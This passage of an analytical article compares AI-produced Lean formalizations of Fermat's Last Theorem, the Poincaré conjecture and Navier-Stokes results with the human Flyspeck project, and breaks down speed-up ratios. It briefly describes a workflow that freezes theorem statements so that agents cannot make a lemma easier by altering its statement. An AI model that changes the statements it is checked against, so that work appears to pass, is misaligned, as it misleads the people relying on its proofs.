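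Buzzard's project has funding from October 2024 to September 2029. It has different aims from Claude's, so its five years and Claude's eleven days are not directly comparable. In this phase, Buzzard's team at Imperial wants to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, and it assumes those results for now. Claude's agents proved everything they used, but they proved Mazur's and Ribet's theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem requires, while the Imperial team is writing general theorems that other people can build on.

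In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the published papers. The Lean definition of a modular curve, for example, requires only that the coefficients match in the way described above. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define the term geometrically, and Asher found no proof in the code that connects the two definitions. None of this affects the final theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers. After the run, the team recompiled the whole proof, and both Comparator and nanoda accepted it.

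The code has the same faults as Gauss's, on a larger scale. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the code. By Claude's count, about 40 per cent of the theorem statements in these files are exact copies of one in another file. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repairs.

### The Poincaré conjecture

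According to the Poincaré conjecture, a three-dimensional space that is finite and has no edges can be deformed into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved this in 2002 and 2003 with Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Where the space pinches, one cuts it and caps the ends. Perelman showed that if every loop can shrink to a point, all the pieces disappear after a finite time, which is possible only if the original space was a sphere.

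Perelman's three preprints had fewer than 70 pages in total and left out many details. John Morgan and Gang Tian later wrote a book of more than 500 pages to fill them in.

Two groups released Lean proofs of the Poincaré conjecture on 28 September 2026. One was FrenzyMath, a group based at Peking University, which completed the main body of its proof in half a month, according to its paper *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026). Three AI developers built and ran the agents, with help from several volunteer mathematicians. The agents used publicly available commercial language models. The models and servers cost less than $30,000 for 3.2 million lines, or under a cent per line.

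The second group, Ziyang Qin, Yuan Liao, Ayush Khaitan and Bennett Chow, published its code a few hours before the first. Its paper is *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Chow 2026). The abstract doesn't give the time, size or cost. This group also used Ricci flow, and it formalized a theorem of Edwin Moise that extends the result from smooth spaces to all the others.

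These proofs are better evidence than Fermat's that a formalization can be fast without a library that already covers the background it needs. FrenzyMath had to formalize much of the geometry and analysis behind Perelman's argument because nobody else had. But Morgan and Tian had already written out Perelman's steps in detail, which is much of what a blueprint does. FrenzyMath also didn't explain in its announcement what the volunteers did, so its agents may have needed more mathematical help than Claude's did on Fermat.

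### Results on the Navier-Stokes equations

Anthropic used an internal research model for Fermat, but smaller projects don't need one. In an experiment on Prove2Me, its researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes seven projects that Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University, finished with various collaborators within two or three weeks. Several are about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians want to know when a smooth flow can break down, for instance by becoming infinitely fast at some point.

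In 1982, Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg proved that the points in space and time where a fluid flow breaks down form a set too small to contain a curve. Armstrong's Lean version also proves that the solutions the theorem describes exist. It has 414,000 lines and took about 48 hours.

In another theorem, Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that the flow remains smooth if the cube of its speed, added up over all of space, stays below some fixed limit. The Lean version of this theorem and a related one has 208,000 lines and also took about 48 hours.

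Armstrong starts by giving several published proofs of the same theorem to an agent, which picks the one that looks easiest to formalize. Another agent writes a blueprint, and a lead agent divides the work among up to twelve others. The agents write the most important statements in Lean first and freeze them, so that none can later make a lemma easier by changing its statement. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80 per cent of it right, and more capable models fix the rest.

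This requires one or more subscriptions at $200 a month and, for the largest projects, a server with many processors. It also takes some experience. Armstrong had been formalizing proofs with AI since at least the spring and had written detailed, now public, instructions for the agents. An expert in these equations can also more easily notice if a formal statement is wrong.

People without that background can now do something similar. Liehr and colleagues write that they had to design special workflows to formalize their own papers in February and March, but that by November they largely didn't need to.

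Formalization can also follow a proof much sooner than it used to. One of Armstrong's projects was to formalize a paper on the Navier-Stokes equations that Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol had posted that September. The Lean version took a day or two. By comparison, Flyspeck finished 16 years after Hales and Ferguson announced their proof.

| Proof | Elapsed time | Input | Human role | Lines of Lean |
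|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days, after failed attempts | Mathlib, 154-page account, part of a blueprint, 106 adapted files | wrote the one-line statement, sometimes set priorities | 13 million |
| Poincaré conjecture (FrenzyMath) | half a month for the main body | book of more than 500 pages | three developers ran the agents, volunteer mathematicians helped | 3.2 million |
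| Poincaré conjecture (Qin, Liao, Khaitan and Chow) | not in the abstract | Hamilton and Perelman's proof | not in the abstract | not in the abstract |
| Caffarelli-Kohn-Nirenberg theorem (Armstrong) | about 48 hours | several papers, blueprint written by AI | chose the theorem and sources, wrote prompts | 414,000 |
| Escauriaza-Seregin-Šverák theorem (Armstrong) | about 48 hours | published proofs | as above | 208,000 |
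| Armstrong and Vicol's paper on diffusion (Armstrong) | about 36 hours | 145-page paper | as above | 270,000 |

The size of each formalization depends heavily on how much background the proof needs. Armstrong and Vicol's paper took fewer than 2,000 lines of code per page, the Poincaré conjecture about 6,000 and Gauss's 24-dimensional proof about 7,000. Fermat's Last Theorem took about 84,000 lines for each page of Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Their paper cites theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others that the agents had to prove, and duplicated code adds to the total.

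### The Kepler conjecture in Lean

A Lean proof of the Kepler conjecture would allow the closest comparison with Flyspeck, because the theorem would be almost the same. The conjecture is on the problem list of lean-eval, a public benchmark for AI systems. Its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* says that Comparator checks each solution, which must be correct but need not be readable or reusable.

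In June 2026, Lean's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* still listed the problem as "Not yet solved". Nobody seems to have announced a Lean proof between then and early December, though a solution on the lean-eval leaderboard could have attracted little notice. AI systems have solved many other hard problems there. By late November, the leaderboard listed 264 solutions by Axiom Math's Axiom Prover.

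One of them is closely related to Viazovska's proofs and concerns functions in dimensions 8 and 24 that depend only on the distance from the origin and shrink quickly. Viazovska, Cohn and three others proved that every such function, not just the magic ones, is completely determined by its values and slopes at the lattice distances, together with those of its Fourier transform.

According to the Kepler problem's page, Mathlib had volume and limits but lacked packing density, tools for Voronoi cells, interval arithmetic like Flyspeck's, and a framework for the linear programs and nonlinear inequalities. The Sphere Packing Project had already defined packing density in its own code.

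The page gets some of Flyspeck's history wrong. It credits Isabelle with checking the linear programs, but Hales and colleagues checked those in HOL Light and used Isabelle to list the tame graphs. It also puts the number of linear programs at about 100,000, while Flyspeck checked 43,078. The higher number probably comes from the 1998 proof, which the page describes instead of the simpler version that Flyspeck verified.

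The Lean problem requires slightly more than Flyspeck proved. It states that the best density equals π/√18, so a solution must also show that some packing reaches this density, which is easy compared with the rest.

Flyspeck's half a million lines already spell out every step in a formal language, so an AI system could translate them lemma by lemma instead of working from prose. If nobody has proved the Kepler conjecture in Lean yet, the amount of code is unlikely to be the main reason, since the Fermat proof is about 26 times as long as Flyspeck.

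An AI system could also write the programs that check the calculations, and perhaps find inequalities that are easier to verify. But Lean would still have to check the nonlinear inequalities, which took HOL Light about 5,000 CPU hours. On a 96-core machine like the one Anthropic used to compile the Fermat proof, that would take a little over two days if Lean were as fast as HOL Light. Lean might be faster, because its kernel, unlike HOL Light's, has built-in arithmetic for whole numbers.

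Lean can also run compiled code and accept the answer, much as Isabelle did for the tame graphs. This would save a lot of time but add an axiom to the proof. If Comparator allowed only the three standard axioms, it would reject such a proof.

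## How many times faster: comparing the times

Flyspeck took eleven years from start to finish, whereas Gauss's five days were only the last part of a project. The table below compares the three formalizations. The figures for Flyspeck come from Hales and from Hales and colleagues, and most of the others come from Math, Inc. and from Hariharan and colleagues.

| | Dimension 3 (Flyspeck) | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
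|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2003 | March 2024 | early 2026, exact date undisclosed |
| End | 10 August 2014 | by 30 January 2026 | early 2026, exact date undisclosed |
| Elapsed time | about 4,225 days | about 700 days, including 5 for Gauss's final run | 14 days |
| Human labour | about 20 work-years | no published figure | undisclosed |
| Input | 300-page proof, which the team rewrote | 25-page paper; Gauss also had a blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | 17-page paper and the dimension 8 code |
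| Library | HOL Light's, which the team had to extend | Mathlib, about 2 million lines | Mathlib and the dimension 8 code |
| Lines | about 500,000 | 60,000 after shortening | about 120,000 |
| Computation | about 5,000 CPU hours to check the inequalities | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Finished when | two proof assistants had checked all the parts | Lean accepted a sorry-free proof | Lean accepted a sorry-free proof |

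Elapsed time is the only measure available for all three projects, because figures for labour and computing are missing for the Lean projects. Even elapsed time depends on the start and end dates chosen. Flyspeck began in 2003, but major work on formalizing the text began only in 2008. The Sphere Packing Project's *The Story* dates Hariharan and Viazovska's first meeting about the project to late February 2024, a little before the official launch. The 700 days above run from the start of March to the day the team learned that Gauss had finished.

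### Ratios from 845 to 1.3

| Comparison | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck ÷ Gauss's dimension 8 run | 845 | a whole project against the last stretch of another |
| Flyspeck's text work (about six years) ÷ Gauss's dimension 8 run | 440 | the same, without Flyspeck's early years |
| Flyspeck ÷ Gauss's dimension 24 run | 302 | a whole project against a run that began with a paper and related code |
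| Forecast for the rest of dimension 8 (six months) ÷ Gauss's run | 36 | how much faster Gauss finished than the team expected to |
| Flyspeck ÷ whole dimension 8 project | 6 | two projects from start to verified theorem |
| Expected length of the dimension 8 project ÷ actual length | 1.3 | how much Gauss shortened that project |

The ratio of 36 comes closest to measuring what Gauss added. Gauss and the team worked on the same theorem with the same definitions, blueprint and library, so most of the differences between Flyspeck and the Lean projects don't affect this ratio. But the six-month figure is a forecast reported by Math, Inc., and it probably assumes help from other AI systems.

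The ratio of 1.3 is for the same run but includes the earlier human work. The team had spent about 700 days and expected to need 180 more, or 880 in total. Gauss cut the total to about 700, and 880 ÷ 700 is about 1.3. Even a system that finished the proof instantly would have had almost the same ratio, because people had already spent nearly four-fifths of the expected time.

### Three factors behind 845

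The largest ratio is the product of three smaller ones:

(4,225 ÷ 880) × (880 ÷ 180) × (180 ÷ 5) = 4.8 × 4.9 × 36 ≈ 845

Flyspeck took 4.8 times as long as the dimension 8 project would have taken without Gauss's final run. This factor reflects differences in the proofs, libraries, software and staffing, as well as the AI help the dimension 8 team had already received. The factor of 4.9 arises because Gauss had to do only the last 180 days' worth of an 880-day project. These two factors multiply to about 23, and the remaining factor of 36 in the 845 is Gauss's speed on the work that was left.

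This calculation is only as reliable as the six-month forecast. If the team would have finished in three months, the factors would be 5.3, 8.8 and 18. If it would have needed a year, they would be 4.0, 2.9 and 73. Even in the second case, Gauss's factor of 73 is less than a tenth of the headline number, 845.

### The proofs and the libraries

No published data show how much of the 4.8 comes from the proofs and how much from the libraries, but both clearly matter.

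Flyspeck's proof needed far more calculation than Viazovska's. The final check of its nonlinear inequalities in HOL Light took six and a half days on 32 processor cores, longer than Gauss's whole run in dimension 8. That check would have taken just as long on those machines even if an AI system had written all half a million lines of Flyspeck instantly. Hales also spent much of the eleven years changing the mathematics, whereas Viazovska's proof was short, settled and already published when the Lean project began. Lee had also replaced its one numerical step with algebra.

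Libraries affect the comparison partly because each project's time includes a different share of the work of building them. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017, three years after Flyspeck ended. By October 2026 it contained nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. The 700 days for dimension 8 include almost none of that work, whereas Flyspeck's eleven years include much of Harrison's work on volume and polyhedra.

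Whether Gauss could formalize a proof at all could depend on what Lean's library already contained. Poiroux told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, and that the company "couldn't formalize proofs [in those areas] at present". So Gauss might have been unable to formalize a proof of similar length in another field.

This limit seems to have weakened within months, because FrenzyMath supplied much of the missing background for the Poincaré conjecture itself. A missing library still means more work, but an AI system can now do a lot of it quickly.

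### The blueprint and the test in dimension 24

In dimension 8, Gauss had a plan that people had been refining for almost two years. Making that plan may have been most of the work, because deciding how to divide a proof into lemmas is often harder than proving each one.

The 24-dimensional run is a partial test of this. Nobody wrote a blueprint for it, so Gauss had to work out which lemmas it needed, how to state them and in what order to prove them. It still finished in two weeks, which shows that a human blueprint for the particular proof wasn't necessary.

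Gauss could reuse much of the dimension 8 code, so the run doesn't show what it could have done without the earlier project. People had written some of that code and Gauss had written the rest, so working out the human share would require a record of who wrote each reused lemma as well as a full count.

To measure more clearly how much the dimension 8 code helped, Math, Inc. could give Gauss only the 24-dimensional paper and Mathlib, then compare the running time with that of the original run. It doesn't seem to have published such a test.

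There is also no forecast of how long people would have needed for dimension 24, so there is no counterpart to the ratio of 36. If they could have adapted the finished dimension 8 code in six months, Gauss was about 13 times faster. If they had needed a year, it was 26 times faster. Even if they had needed as long as the whole dimension 8 project, with nothing to reuse, the ratio would be 63. All three ratios are well below 302, which again reflects everything that made Flyspeck slow.

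### People's hours and machine hours

Elapsed time also doesn't account for how many people or processes were working. If ten people had completed Flyspeck's 20 work-years in two years, the ratio would have been 146 instead of 845.

Gauss could work day and night, so its five days were 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks. One person working full-time for six months puts in about 1,040 hours, less than nine times as many. But Gauss may have run many processes at once, and Poiroux (2026) didn't give the number.

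The comparison depends heavily on how many processes Gauss ran at once. At 2,000 hours per work-year, Flyspeck took about 40,000 hours of human labour. Gauss would have used about as many machine hours if it had run 333 processes for five days. There is no evidence that it ran so many, but the elapsed time alone doesn't rule it out.

Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone comparing Gauss's efficiency with a person's should count every process. But only the date matters to someone waiting for a proof, and being able to start many processes at once is a real advantage of AI. A project can't easily hire a hundred people who know both Lean and modular forms, and even if it could, they would need time to learn the code and divide up the work.

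### Different finishing lines

In one respect, Gauss's proofs are more complete than Flyspeck's. Each is a single Lean development, while Flyspeck combined results from hundreds of separate sessions and relied on a hand translation between two proof assistants.

Flyspeck wasn't a polished library either. Apart from Harrison's contributions, its lemmas were mostly no more general than the proof required. In 2022, eight years after the project ended, Hales wrote that it would still benefit from being organized and made available for other purposes. His model was the Math Components library, which did this for the formal proof of another famous theorem. So the untidiness of Gauss's code isn't a good reason to reduce the ratio of 845.

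A better reason to doubt the ratio of 36 is that the team meant to write reusable code throughout, so its six-month forecast probably included some of the tidying that Gauss didn't do in its five days. Counting from 30 January, the six months ended in late July. In September, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) reported that the work was still unfinished. If the forecast was for a finished library, Gauss hadn't saved the team any time by then.

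The factor of 36 therefore applies only to getting a proof that Lean accepts. Gauss didn't necessarily slow the rest of the project down. The team might have missed its own forecast anyway, and volunteers may have felt less urgency once the theorem was verified. There was also much more code to clean up than before.

About 29 days passed between the start of Gauss's final run and the joint announcement on 23 February, and the maintainers spent most of them reviewing the code. Counting all 29 days lowers the ratio from 36 to about 6. A second review might go faster, because some of that time went into discussions with the company and the maintainers had never reviewed anything like this before.

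### Why lines of code are a poor unit

Math, Inc. compares its work with human projects mainly by size. It notes that the largest projects by human teams take a decade or longer and rarely exceed about 500,000 lines, a description that fits Flyspeck. The company writes that with Gauss, "a three-week effort now reaches a scale that, until very recently ...".

The company's own figures show that lines per day is a poor measure of speed, because improving the code by shortening it makes Gauss look slower even though the theorems proved are the same. Gauss's formalization peaked at 500,000 lines, the same size as Flyspeck, and then shrank to about 200,000. Excluding the 20,000 lines that were there at the start, Gauss's 19 days of work come to about 25,000 lines a day at the peak and 9,500 after shortening. Flyspeck averaged 118 lines a day, which makes Gauss 214 times faster by the first count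 and 80 times faster by the second.

The same number of lines could also represent very different amounts of work, depending on the author. In Flyspeck, Harrison wrote compact proofs, while Hales used macros that produced long scripts from a few keystrokes. AI systems make line counts even harder to compare because, as Avigad writes, their proofs "tend to be verbose and narrowly focused on the task at hand".

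The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example of how poorly line counts measure mathematical content. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib but only about a tenth as many theorems. The two projects may count theorems differently, and proofs of deep results are naturally longer than the average library lemma. Even so, the Fermat proof surely doesn't contain five times as much mathematics as Mathlib.

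The number of theorems is an imperfect measure, since an AI system can prove the same small fact many times under different names. The fairest way to compare speeds is to time the proof of a fixed theorem from a fixed starting point. The rest of the dimension 8 proof is therefore a better unit than any number of lines, even though only Gauss finished it.

### Published comparisons

Several writers have set Flyspeck beside the work of AI systems, but none of the accounts discussed here calculates a ratio.

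In his October 2026 essay on Lean, Hales uses Flyspeck's 20 work-years and half a million lines to show how much work formalization took when people had to do it by hand. He calls autoformalization "the realization of that dream" of greater automation and writes that it became a practical reality in 2026. He compares labour, which avoids the problem with calendar time, but he gives no figure for the labour behind Gauss's runs.

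Hales's list of milestones includes the 24-dimensional run but not the five-day run in dimension 8. This choice is consistent with his definition of autoformalization, in which an AI system reads a paper and produces the formal proof. The dimension 8 run fits that definition less well, because Gauss began with a partly finished formalization. Hales calls the 2025 formalization of the prime number theorem only a "quasi-autoformalization", since people had to guide Gauss when it got stuck.

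Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes Flyspeck, which ran from 2003 to 2014, and then Claude's eleven days on Fermat. Dividing the first time by the second would give 384, a ratio with many of the same problems as 845. Bailey notes that proof-checking software has "advanced considerably" since Flyspeck, which is one of the other causes of the gap. Bailey also wrongly dates the start of the Imperial College project on Fermat to just a few weeks earlier; it began in 2024.

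Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* makes the more informative comparison, between the days Gauss took and the months the team expected to need. It also states that Gauss worked this fast "once that scaffolding existed".

### Is the speed-up real?

The best evidence for a real change in speed is that Gauss took over a project already in progress. Only who was doing the work changed, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of formalization offers. Even if the team could have finished in one month instead of the forecast six, Gauss would still have been six times faster. The 24-dimensional run followed within weeks, so the success in dimension 8 didn't depend on having a blueprint for every proof.

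The five days leave out the roughly two months Math, Inc. spent improving Gauss after its earlier work on the project. Adding those months gives 65 days and lowers the ratio from 36 to about 2.8. There is some case for including them, since Flyspeck's total includes the time Solovyev spent building tools to check the inequalities. But Gauss is a general tool that was ready to use again at once, so it would be odd to count all that time toward its first big success.

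Selection is a more serious reason for doubt. Flyspeck's eleven years include all its false starts, such as the list of tame graphs that the team had to replace when the definition changed. Gauss's five days cover one successful run, which Math, Inc. hadn't expected. If the company had also tried Gauss on ten other proofs and failed, the public might never have heard about those failures, and leaving them out could make Gauss look faster than it is.

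Gauss's speed in January probably wasn't just luck, because other groups had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture in similar times by September. Those were famous, difficult targets, so the groups probably didn't pick them for being easy. But Claude's eleven days don't seem to include its failed attempts at Fermat, and groups that give up on a proof rarely announce it. The published times show how fast a formalization can now be, but without a record of the failures, we can't use them to estimate how long the next one is likely to take.
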